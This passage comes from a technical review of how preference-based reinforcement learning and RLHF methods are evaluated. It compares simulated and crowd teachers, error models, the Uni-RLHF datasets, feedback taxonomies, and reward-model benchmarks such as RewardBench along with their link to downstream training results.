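MRN scores higher than PEBBLE with every teacher except the one that makes random mistakes. With the oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, the gaps are roughly no larger than the spread between runs, so MRN's lead is uncertain. But a paper that tested only with an oracle would have presented MRN as an improvement, and someone who then used it with careless participants might have gotten better results with PEBBLE.

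### Fifty people for every question

None of this shows which teacher is most like a person. Metcalf and colleagues compared the oracle with people because it is the simulated teacher researchers use most. They trained the walker to stand, walk and run. Every 20,000 training steps they selected 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people judged each pair. They used the majority answer as the label and discarded the pair if the majority chose "cannot tell". Each policy trained on human labels received 100 per round for ten rounds, or 1,000 in all. Other policies learned from the same number of oracle labels.

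| Normalised return, human / synthetic labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the last feedback round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Agents trained on human and synthetic labels performed almost equally well until the last round. From then on, the agents with synthetic labels did better on all three tasks, and the agent learning to stand from human labels barely improved.

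At the very start, people did better. The agents were identical until the first feedback, so the crowd and the oracle could judge exactly the same clips. After 20,000 more steps, the human-taught agents had normalised returns of 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, against 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96. (The 1.01 doesn't mean that the agent could run. The comparison is with an agent that had trained on the true reward for equally long, and it had barely started to learn.)

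Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties, because the crowd often called them in that round and the oracle never did. This explanation fits the result with B-Pref's Equal teacher. It also means a better program might have matched the crowd, but Metcalf and colleagues tried only the oracle.

They explain the late gap by saying that people find clips harder to judge once the agent is close to the target behaviour. Their own data make this less convincing. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, and people who can't tell clips apart shouldn't agree more. The crowd may instead have shared a standard that differed from the reward formula. Agents are scored with the same formula the oracle uses, which the crowd never saw, so an agent could do exactly what the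 crowd wanted and still score lower. One agent that people had taught to "walk" had both feet off the ground in one frame, which makes it a run. The crowd may not have noticed this, or may not have minded.

Choosing labels that people agree on didn't solve the problem. After the first round, agents trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for agents trained on 100 random pairs. The pairs with the most agreement may be the easy ones, and the reward model learns less from those.

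The majority of 50 people is also a much steadier teacher than one person. If each person picks the better clip 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, roughly the same error rate as B-Pref's mistaken teacher. Voting doesn't remove errors that most people share, such as preferring a flashy but slow stride to a faster one. A study with one teacher per agent, which is closer to how someone would train a household robot, could give quite different results.

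Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop methods and test their parts. They also warn that conclusions about how well methods perform may not carry over to people, particularly after the last round of feedback. Both statements seem fair, but neither addresses the most important question for a benchmark, which is whether an oracle and a crowd would rank two methods in the same order. The experiment can't answer this because it used only one learning method.

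### Does the order of methods survive?

The evidence is patchy. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares methods that learn from fixed sets of clips. Its own method, DPPO, had the best average with both human and scripted labels. One rival did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, so the gaps between methods changed. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't treat human and scripted teachers as interchangeable. In Uni-RLHF, as described earlier, changing the reward network reversed which kind of label scored higher.

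Average scores can hide such differences. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels over seven datasets. Most of the individual scores were close, but on one walker dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, which the paper calls a slight drop. (Two of the seven datasets have identical scripted scores and spreads, which may be a copying error.)

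Human labels were also modestly less effective than synthetic ones on Atari games. Christiano and colleagues found that, on most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. They suggest mistakes, differences between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons. A simulated teacher in B-Pref can imitate mistakes, but it doesn't model differences between contractors or an uneven pace.

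### People don't make mistakes at random

A simulated teacher that errs 10% of the time would be a good substitute if people erred about 10% of the time, and on random pairs. The measured rates vary enormously:

| Who judged | Task | Labels that didn't match the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Atari games | 5–10% |
| Majority of 50 people, first round | Walker: walk, stand, run | 25%, 29%, 42% |
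| Five students | One-legged robot doing backflips | Nearly 40% |
| Annotators, two datasets | Simulated hand with a pen | 55%, 60% |

The Atari figures come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which found that such error rates did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The walker figures, from Metcalf and colleagues, include pairs that the crowd called ties but the oracle didn't. The students worked for Cheng and colleagues, who told them only that the robot should do backflips.

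*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports the figures for the pen and describes the labels as exceptionally noisy. But random labels would contradict the reward about 50% of the time. Unless the dataset is very small, 60% suggests that people were judging by a different standard rather than being careless. The paper also adds random errors to labels for a four-legged robot and finds that every method gets worse as the error rate approaches 50%. That is bound to happen, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and it doesn't show what was wrong with the labels for the pen.

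The backflip result also suggests that human disagreement isn't random. RIME trained a robot to do several backflips in a row from only 100 labels, even though nearly 40% of them contradicted the experts' reward formula. The same method does very badly on the walker when errors at that rate are random. The tasks and budgets differ, so this is only a hint.

People may also be judging something that the formula leaves out. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's true return above the video. It gives an example pair in which the clip with the higher return looks clumsy, and reports that most labellers preferred the other clip in such pairs, but gives no counts. The volunteers were supposed to use the return when they couldn't decide, so their labels on difficult pairs were partly based on it, as a simulated labeller's would be.

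All six B-Pref teachers also judge a clip by the rewards inside it, not by regret (how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the two rules on 100 randomly generated tasks, using simulated labels generated from each rule. Regret-based labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than reward-based labels at every dataset size, with and without noise. A person who judges by regret may therefore be a better teacher than the oracle, but B-Pref's settings can't simulate such a person.

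### The same number of errors in different places

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses simulated teachers whose errors depend on the clips being compared. B-Pref's mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1 for every pair of clips. Li and colleagues make errors more likely when the clips are similar, when the applied torques differ in size, or when the reward model is uncertain about the pair, and they also combine these rules. In each case they keep the overall error rate the same and change only which pairs the teacher gets wrong.

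They trained RIME with these teachers, using five runs per condition. Some of the average returns were:

| Where the errors fall | Walker, 10% errors | HalfCheetah, 10% | Quadruped, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 848 | 652 | 575 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 777 | 585 | 443 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 918 | 550 | 460 | 2 |
| Similar clips that the model is unsure about | 762 | 562 | 326 | 0 |

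Non-random errors gave lower returns than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and error type when 10% of labels were wrong, and in 16 of the 24 when 40% were. Many of the gaps are smaller than the spread between runs, but some are large. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained with 40% of labels wrong can earn about half the return it earns at 10%, or none, depending on the type of error.

RIME has trouble because it flags labels that contradict a confident prediction by the reward model. When the prediction for a pair is uncertain, RIME flags neither possible label, so it misses a wrong one.

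Errors can also fall where they do little damage. On the walker at a 40% error rate, an agent trained with mistakes about similar clips reached a return of 360, compared with 120 for random mistakes. Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so mixing them up does little harm. A small vision-language model that replaced the teacher on a pole-balancing task got 46% of its answers wrong, yet its agent did far better than one trained with the same share of random errors. Two larger models showed no such advantage.

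The ranking of methods changes too. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to detect wrong labels. They report that RIME did not rank first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. The HalfCheetah result is less damaging to RIME than it looks, because PEBBLE had already matched it there when the errors were random. On the other two robots, RIME had been well ahead with random errors, at 838 to 692 and 416 to 209.

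Li and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so they haven't shown that people err in these ways. Their simulated teachers are better motivated than B-Pref's, but they are still guesses. B-Pref's error models also remain in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to change 16% or 28% of its scripted labels, and explains that researchers often do this to make scripted studies more credible. Varying the error rate is better than assuming perfect answers, but it makes a study more credible only if the added errors resemble people's.

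### Which comparisons can a program settle?

Researchers can use a simulated teacher to settle questions that don't depend on how people behave, such as whether a method recovers a known reward from correct labels, whether PEBBLE still works without its warm-up, and how quickly performance falls as random errors increase. A program works better than people here because the researcher can hold every answer fixed and change one part of the method at a time.

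Choosing a method for use with people is harder. A method is a sensible candidate for a human study if it beats another by more than the spread between runs, both with all six B-Pref teachers and with several kinds of clip-dependent error. If the order changes from one teacher to another, as it did for MRN and PEBBLE, the simulation shows only that which method is better depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Averaging over the teachers wouldn't help, because nobody knows how common each kind of mistake is.

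Simulated teachers can't show how many minutes a session takes with real people, how those people will interpret a question, or whether they would rather rate clips than compare them. B-Pref's simulated teachers also don't change how they judge as they see more pairs.

Researchers could improve the simulated teachers by first measuring how people judge. In a pilot study, participants could compare a few hundred pairs from a task with a known reward, ranging from close calls to obvious choices and from similar to very different options. Researchers could then measure how $N$ changes with each of these features, and how often people call a tie or refuse to answer. This would be a fairly cheap way to get the more human-like simulated errors that Cheng and colleagues ask for.

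At least two learning methods would still have to rank in the same order with the new teacher's answers as with people's. Metcalf and colleagues' design did not test this.

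## Can human feedback be put in one format, collected once and reused?

Instead of simulating people, researchers could collect human feedback once, publish it and let every laboratory train on the same data. They could then test new methods on real judgements without running a new study, and two laboratories would at least know that their labels were identical. *Uni-RLHF*, designed for this purpose, combines a labelling website, a standard format for storing five types of feedback, and a collection of published crowd labels.

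Collecting feedback once in a single format and reusing it can fail if the record leaves out something that mattered to the person who gave it, or if the behaviour they judged is of little use for training a later agent.

### One clip, five records

Take a clip of the walker that lasts 200 steps, the length Uni-RLHF uses. That is 1.6 seconds of simulated time, but at 50 steps per second of video it takes four seconds to watch. In clip A the walker moves fast with its torso high, stumbles at step 130 and recovers by step 160. In clip B it walks slowly and steadily with a lower torso. Each type of feedback might produce a record like this:

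| Type | What the person does | Record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Picks the better clip | A, B, (0, 1) | How much better B is, and why |
| Attribute | Compares the clips on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and humanness | A, B, and five pairs: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0), (0, 1) | Which attributes matter most |
| Evaluative | Rates one clip as bad, average or good | A, 1 | What this person counts as average |
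| Visual | Marks the important objects in a picture | The corners of a box around the left foot | Whether the foot is doing something right or wrong |
| Keypoint | Marks the important moments | A, {130, 160} | What happened at those moments |

B wins the comparison because Uni-RLHF's instructions rank a steady gait above distance. Steadiness also affects the attribute labels, since annotators must mark a stumbling walker down on stride, however long its steps are.

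One website can collect all five types of feedback, but a learning algorithm can't use them interchangeably. Only comparisons, attribute labels and ratings train a reward model. The software uses boxes to highlight parts of the policy's input image, and it gives the policy the predicted state at the nearest keypoint as a subgoal. Using keypoints this way makes sense in a maze, where workers mark the turns on the way to the target. But if someone labeling the walker marks step 130 because the robot stumbled there, the agent would get the stumble as a subgoal, and nobody could spot the mistake from the record.

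Converting one type of feedback into another often works in only one direction. If a person rates one clip 1 and another 2, a program can infer which clip they prefer, but it can't recover the two ratings from that preference.

The same attribute labels can train either a fast robot or a natural-looking one, which plain comparisons can't do. Uni-RLHF fits a model that scores each clip from 0 to 1 on every attribute, then ranks clips by how close their scores are to a target. Suppose clip A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for humanness, and clip B scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the target is (1, 0.5), the distances are 0.14 for A and 0.76 for B, so A ranks higher. If the target is (0.3, 1), they are 0.85 and 0.20, so B ranks higher. However, annotators have to make five judgements per pair instead of one.

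Uni-RLHF reports training results for comparative, attribute and keypoint feedback. In a small check of the attribute results, five people watched three clips of a walker set to different levels of humanness. All five identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least human-like one. Keypoints raised the average score from 60 to 132 in one maze and from 97 to 151 in another, with three seeds each and spreads of 25 to 60 points.

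### Nine dimensions and seven qualities

Uni-RLHF's five types leave out demonstrations, corrections and instructions in words. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to cover everything. They surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions. The last two columns apply these to someone who answers a comparison and someone who types "keep your torso upright" without being asked:

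| Dimension | Options | Comparing two clips | Typing an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate | Instruct |
| Expression | Explicit, implicit | Explicit | Implicit |
| Engagement | Reactive, proactive | Reactive | Proactive |
| Relation to other behaviour | Absolute, relative | Relative | Absolute |
| Content | Instance, feature, meta-level | Instance | Feature |
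| Actuality | Observed, hypothetical | Observed | Hypothetical |
| Time span | State, segment, episode, entire behaviour | Segment | Entire behaviour |
| Size of the choice set | Binary, discrete, infinite | Binary, or three options with ties | Practically infinite |
| Exclusivity | Single source, mixed | Single source | Mixed |

The two differ on all nine, so a single format would have to hold a lot. Some of the boundaries are debatable. A typed sentence counts as implicit because software has to interpret it, even though it was deliberate. "Keep your torso upright" could also count as a description, since Metz and colleagues put rules and constraints in that category.

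They also list seven qualities of good feedback. For the person, it should be expressive and easy to give. The interface should capture it definitely, including how sure the person was, and the feedback should depend as little as possible on unrecorded context. For the reward model, it should be precise (consistent when repeated), unbiased and informative.

Researchers can't measure most of these properties from a finished file of labels. Measuring precision requires asking the same question more than once, measuring ease requires timing people or asking how tiring the work was, and measuring bias requires questions with a known answer. Anyone planning a shared dataset therefore has to build in these checks before collection starts.

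Consistency and expressiveness can also conflict. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed clips to be the most consistent type of feedback, and instructions or descriptions to feel more expressive. They draw these hypotheses from the literature, and the framework doesn't establish how much consistency is worth giving up for more expressive feedback.

*RLHF-Blender*, an interface some of the same researchers proposed in 2023, is meant for testing such questions. Experimenters can configure it to collect demonstrations, rankings, comparisons or natural-language instructions, and study how human factors affect each. The Uni-RLHF paper, which presents a competing tool, said that RLHF-Blender didn't scale to more environments and had not yet been through a user study. These criticisms may be out of date.

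### Every answer as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a more compact proposal, which treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, guided by the reward the person has in mind. Someone comparing two clips chooses between them. Someone who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue, and someone who gives a demonstration chooses one of the many ways they could have done the task.

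In the usual version of this model, choosing option $c$ stands for some behaviour with return $R(c)$, and the probability of choosing it from a set $C$ is

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, and $\beta$ again sets how closely choices follow the returns. With $\beta = 1$, if letting the robot continue gives a return of 1 and stopping it gives 3, the person stops it with probability 0.88.

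With a shared formula, a learner can combine different types of feedback without anyone deciding by hand how much each should count. *MAVRL* (2026) does this with a separate probability model for each type. Suppose a learner thinks a person is equally likely to care about speed or steadiness. The person picks a slow, steady clip over a fast, lurching one, which has probability 0.27 if they care about speed and 0.73 if they care about steadiness. They then switch off a lurching robot, which has probability 0.12 if they care about speed and 0.88 if they care about steadiness. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.032 for speed and 0.642 for steadiness, so the learner is now 95% sure that the person cares about steadiness.

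The calculation is accurate only if the learner assumes the right set of options. Suppose a person demonstrates a gait with a return of 5, and the only other gaits they could have demonstrated have returns of 4 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of this demonstration is 0.72. If the learner wrongly assumes that the person could also have demonstrated a gait with a return of 10, the probability falls to 0.007. To explain the demonstration, the learner will lower its estimate of the better gait's return.

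A reusable record would have to include what the person could have done as well as what they did. A record of a comparison already includes both, because it contains the two clips the person chose between. For a demonstration, somebody has to describe the controls and the person's skill. In Uni-RLHF's visual feedback, a detector draws boxes around all the objects it finds, and the person removes the irrelevant ones. If the file keeps only the remaining boxes, nobody can tell whether the person rejected an object or the detector missed it.

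### What happened when researchers combined six types

Some types of feedback might make up for the weaknesses of others. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this on ten tasks: six simulated robots that move around, a robot arm and three driving scenarios. No people took part. Programs generated all the feedback from the true reward or from agents that had already learned the task:

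| Type | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Put clips into ten bands by return |
| Comparisons | Picked the clip with the higher return and dropped near-ties |
| Demonstrations | Recorded expert agents and treated their clips as better than random behaviour |
| Corrections | Restarted an expert from the same state and kept its clip if it scored higher |
| Descriptions | Grouped similar states and actions, and gave each group its average reward |
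| Descriptive preferences | Compared the average rewards of two groups |

The researchers made five datasets, each with 10,000 clips, or 10,000 groups for the descriptive types. Agents trained on a single type of feedback matched the experts in three environments but fell well short in others, including the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant. The two descriptive types generally did best, though demonstrations did better on the swimmer. Descriptive feedback was also less affected by errors the researchers added.

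These rankings are little evidence of how the feedback types would compare if people provided them. For the walker, a simulated "description" consists of 17 numbers for the state, six for the torques and an average reward, and the program supplied 10,000 of them, which no person could do. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice. The rankings are better read as showing that comparisons aren't necessarily the best type when a program can provide any of the others without human effort.

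The researchers also found that how closely a learned reward followed the true one hardly predicted how well the agent performed. On Ant the match was close but the agents did poorly, while on a humanoid robot the match was weaker and the agents nearly reached expert level. To grade a set of labels, an organiser therefore has to train agents on it, not just check how well a reward model fits the true reward.

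Combining feedback types gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models, and also tried giving more weight to predictions with lower uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single feedback type. On the walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary experiments, selected combinations did better than all six together. In the abstract, they call the work a "strong indicator" of the potential of combined feedback, which seems to overstate these results.

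Kaufmann and colleagues explain that, besides averaging, researchers can convert one type of feedback into another before training, or use each type for a different purpose, such as one for the goal and another for safety limits. Using each type for a different purpose suits Uni-RLHF's keypoints, which did not need to be converted into a reward.

### About 100 workers and 30 tasks

Uni-RLHF hired about 100 crowdworkers, aged 18 to 45, with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. They labelled recorded behaviour from 30 tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and driving. The robot recordings came from D4RL, a public collection. A typical task has 2,000 labelled pairs of clips, which would take a little over two hours to watch if each pair played side by side for four seconds.

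The workers read a task description and saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in some pairs that experts had already judged, and discarded labels from workers whose accuracy on those pairs fell below a threshold. With both the examples and the filter, agreement with the experts reached 98% on a left-turn driving task. The filter accounts for some of that agreement, because it removes labels from people who disagree with the experts.

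The average scores look encouraging. On this scale, 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert. The table averages nine datasets of walking, hopping and running robots in the MuJoCo simulator. All three algorithms learn from fixed recordings, and each result uses three seeds and the simpler reward network:

| Algorithm | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
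| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |

With IQL, crowd labels work as well as scripted ones and lead to scores about eight points lower than the true reward does. With the other two algorithms, the same crowd labels give scores more than 20 points lower. The TD3BC row should be read with caution because four of the nine true-reward scores behind it are identical, including their spread, to scores in the IQL results, which suggests a copying error. To turn a set of labels into a benchmark, its organisers also need to specify the learning algorithm or report results for several.

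The choice of reward network can matter just as much. On one hopping dataset, hopper-m-r, IQL with crowd labels scored 87.1 with the simple network and 22.7 with a transformer. The simple network has the higher average across all nine datasets, 73.3 to 69.1, but the transformer leads by 74.9 to 71.6 when hopper-m-r is excluded.

On some datasets, scores barely depend on the reward. Uni-RLHF includes nine recordings of a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or uses a hammer. Agents trained with IQL score below 7 on four of them whatever the source of the reward, even when it is the true one. On a fifth, recorded from an expert opening a door, every score is between 105 and 107. The labels may hardly matter there, because an agent can do well by copying the expert. The developers left out expert Atari recordings for that reason. Shuffling the labels and training again would test whether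 they matter. If the score hardly changes, the dataset doesn't measure whether the agent learned from people.

For Atari, Uni-RLHF claims that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones:

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
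| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

The crowd's average is higher in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap is much smaller than the spread across three seeds. The crowd's advantage is clear only in Breakout. The suggested explanation, that people notice details a simple score misses, is possible, but workers were essentially told to prefer the clip with more points.

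On the left-turn driving task, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for scripted labels and 53% for the true reward. The labeling instructions may explain the gap here. Workers were asked to look first at whether a car arrived or crashed, and to consider speed only if that didn't settle it. The script added up eight reward terms, so a good score on one could offset a bad score on another. A script that followed the written rules might have done as well as the crowd, but Uni-RLHF didn't test one.

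### What fixed answers can't test

Published labels are good for comparing reward models, learning algorithms and ways of handling errors, because every method gets the same answers. They are much less useful for testing how an agent should choose its questions.

If no clip appears twice, 2,000 labelled pairs contain 4,000 clips. Those clips could form almost 8 million pairs, so the file has an answer for about one pair in 4,000. A method can't get answers about the other pairs from the file, but it can from a scripted teacher, which can answer any question about the recordings. In a 2023 benchmark for offline preference learning, Shin, Dragan and Brown used scripted answers on parts of D4RL, according to Uni-RLHF, and found that a suitable way of choosing questions can improve the results.

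To test this with people, Uni-RLHF had to collect new labels for each method, 100 comparisons apiece. On hopper-m-r, the method that asked random questions scored 42.8. Another method started with 20 random questions, then asked two rounds of 40 on which its reward models disagreed most, and scored 63.3. This is a promising result from three seeds. The same test on a maze is harder to trust, because two of its three scores also appear, to the last digit, in the results for the full label set, one of them under a different algorithm.

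Even answers about every recorded pair wouldn't be enough, because the most useful questions change as the agent learns. While the walker keeps falling over, it is useful to ask which of two falls was less bad. Once it can walk, the useful question is which of two gaits is better, and the recordings may contain neither gait. Hu and colleagues (2023) call the mismatch between the questions and the agent's current behaviour "query-policy misalignment". One of Uni-RLHF's question samplers is designed to reduce it during live training by favouring recent behaviour.

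The meaning of an answer can also change if people judge relative to the agent's current policy, as COACH assumes. Suppose the walker earns 200 more points if it takes the wobbly step. Early in training, it usually earns 100 from the position before the step, so the step is worth +100. Later it usually earns 300 from there, so the same step is worth −100. The person would be right to press "good" early on and "bad" later. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes simulations in which an algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether it interpreted feedback as the teacher meant it. A file of key presses should therefore record which version of the agent the person was watching. Comparisons are less prone to this problem because the person can see both alternatives.

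A fixed file can't support live correction. Suppose the recording shows the car in the valley going left when a person would have pushed right. The file doesn't contain what the car would have done after that push. A simulator could compute that, but the person would still have to be there to make the next correction.

### Shared questions and new answers

A shared question pool would solve part of the problem. The organisers could hide the 2,000 answers and let each method reveal 100 of them, so that all methods would choose from the same questions and get the same answers. They could also label every pair from a set of 64 clips, which would take 2,016 labels, almost the same number. A method could then ask for a comparison of any two of those clips. But 64 clips cover far less behaviour than 4,000, and none of them would come from the agent in training.

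Only new rounds of labelling can cover that agent's behaviour, and Uni-RLHF supports them without making the agent wait. In one demonstration with a walker, the software added 20 random pairs to a queue every 10,000 training steps, people labelled them when they could, and the reward model retrained after every 50 new labels. The walker learned to do repeated front flips from 200 comparisons. The paper shows the flips in pictures and videos but gives no score or comparison with another method.

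*Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026), a more recent tool, would suit a service that labels clips for several laboratories. Training programs upload clips to a crowdsourcing website and collect the answers later. The researcher decides when to release the clips, how many answers each person can give and how often each pair appears. The last setting makes it possible to measure agreement. Themis and Uni-RLHF both store a comparison as two clips and a pair of weights, so a common format more or less exists for this one type of feedback.

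Chouliaras and colleagues tested Themis with synthetic teachers and up to 1,000 simulated participants, which shows that it can handle the traffic but not that people find it easy to use. Themis can also add explanations to a clip, such as a map of what influenced the agent's decision. These may help people judge the clip, but they change what people see, so the record has to include whether an explanation was shown.

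New rounds needn't be large. If five methods each submitted 50 pairs of clips in each of four rounds, people would have to answer 1,000 questions covering a little over an hour of footage. Comparing methods across years is harder, because a method entered next year would get its answers from different people. The organisers could include some old pairs in every round to check whether the new workers answer them differently. If they do, the organisers shouldn't compare the new method's score with last year's until they have rerun at least one older method with the new workers.

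## How are language models trained on human feedback compared?

A benchmark for the walker would need regular rounds of new human answers, and language-model researchers already come close to having these. On the public voting site Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Researchers who train language models on human feedback also share preference datasets, training software and tests for reward models.

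The training loop resembles the walker's. The policy is a language model, the observation is a user's question or instruction (the prompt), and the action is a whole answer. Training usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate good answers. A reward model scores each finished answer, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers can check the walker's result against a reward formula, but no formula exists for a helpful answer, so they have to choose a measure of success, such as votes, exam-style tests or the scores of another reward model.

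Outside researchers can download a million conversations between users and ChatGPT (WildChat), human preferences with written reasons (HelpSteer3), and free training libraries. They usually can't get the labels a company pays for, the instructions its annotators follow, or the prompts it trains on. Two laboratories can therefore use the same algorithm and test but completely different human input.

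### How a benchmark scores a reward model

A full training run is expensive, so most comparisons test the reward model alone. *RewardBench* (2024) set the format, in which each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores both answers and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher score, so random guessing gets about 50%. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, calls *RewardBench* the first comprehensive benchmark for reward models. It also lists successors that cover mathematics, subtle changes in content, and 49 real-world scenarios.

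*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of rejected answers per prompt to three. A reward model gets a point only if it scores the chosen answer above all three. Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer without the letter u", and only one of the four answers obeys. If the reward model gives that answer 2.1 and the others 0.3, 1.4 and 2.6, it judges two of the three pairs correctly but gets no point. Random guessing scores 25%. A reward model that judges 90% of pairs correctly would score about 73% if its errors were independent.

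The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: facts, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. If a prompt in the last area asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally and puts both above any wrong answer. The overall score is the plain average of the six area scores. Since 102 prompts have several right answers and 495 test staying on topic, each prompt with several right answers counts nearly five times as much towards the overall score as each prompt that tests staying on topic.

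People's preferences play only a small part in deciding which answers are right. For factual prompts, two language models have to agree on whether an answer is correct. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions. For mathematics, the researchers took the majority answer from several language models and then checked every item by hand. These methods give clear labels, but a reward model can score well on them without predicting what people like.

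*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, along with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. The best reward model tested matched 67% of the votes. Only one person voted on each pair of responses, so the benchmark can't measure how often two voters would agree.

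Reward models that lead on the original RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. The two sets of scores also agree less closely for other groups' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained. The researchers suspect that some developers tuned their models to the older test.

### Do high scores lead to better language models?

Someone who picks a reward model from a leaderboard wants to know whether it will train a better language model. Frick and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both tested this, as did two later studies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) combined experiments with a mathematical analysis of which errors do harm.

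| Study | Reward models | How the researchers used them | What judged the result | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | To choose training examples for one language model | Chatbot Arena voters | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | To pick the best of 16 answers, without training | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | To train one language model with PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72 (calculated from the published scores) |
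| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | To train one language model | Eight standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | To train four small language models | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The correlation of 0.72 for PPO is misleading. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three of the 17 reward models on reversed preferences, and these three scored very badly both on the benchmark and in training. Without them, the correlation is −0.72. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the language model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while another with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2.

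Malik and colleagues attribute this to how well the reward model matches the language model it trains. Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the language model and had learned from similar prompts. All nine produced averages between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The five disappointing reward models, all with benchmark scores above 65, came from a different family or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model. A benchmark could still help researchers avoid the three very poor reward models, though they would probably avoid those without it.

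The reward model that did worst among these 14 in PPO training was the best of all 17 at picking from 16 answers. Training moves the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, while picking leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model scores only ordinary answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, training with a small reward model raised scores mainly by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a reward model about ten times larger.

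Frick and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from people. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, then used each reward model to select its top-ranked answer and a lower-ranked one. They trained a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs using DPO, which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning loop. The nine resulting models were on Chatbot Arena for six days, where users cast 12,190 votes on them and three unmodified models without knowing which was which.

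The best of the nine models scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, so the best should beat the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama scored 1,178, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement on it. The reward model with 340 billion parameters ranked last, and one with 7 billion beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family by a clear margin.

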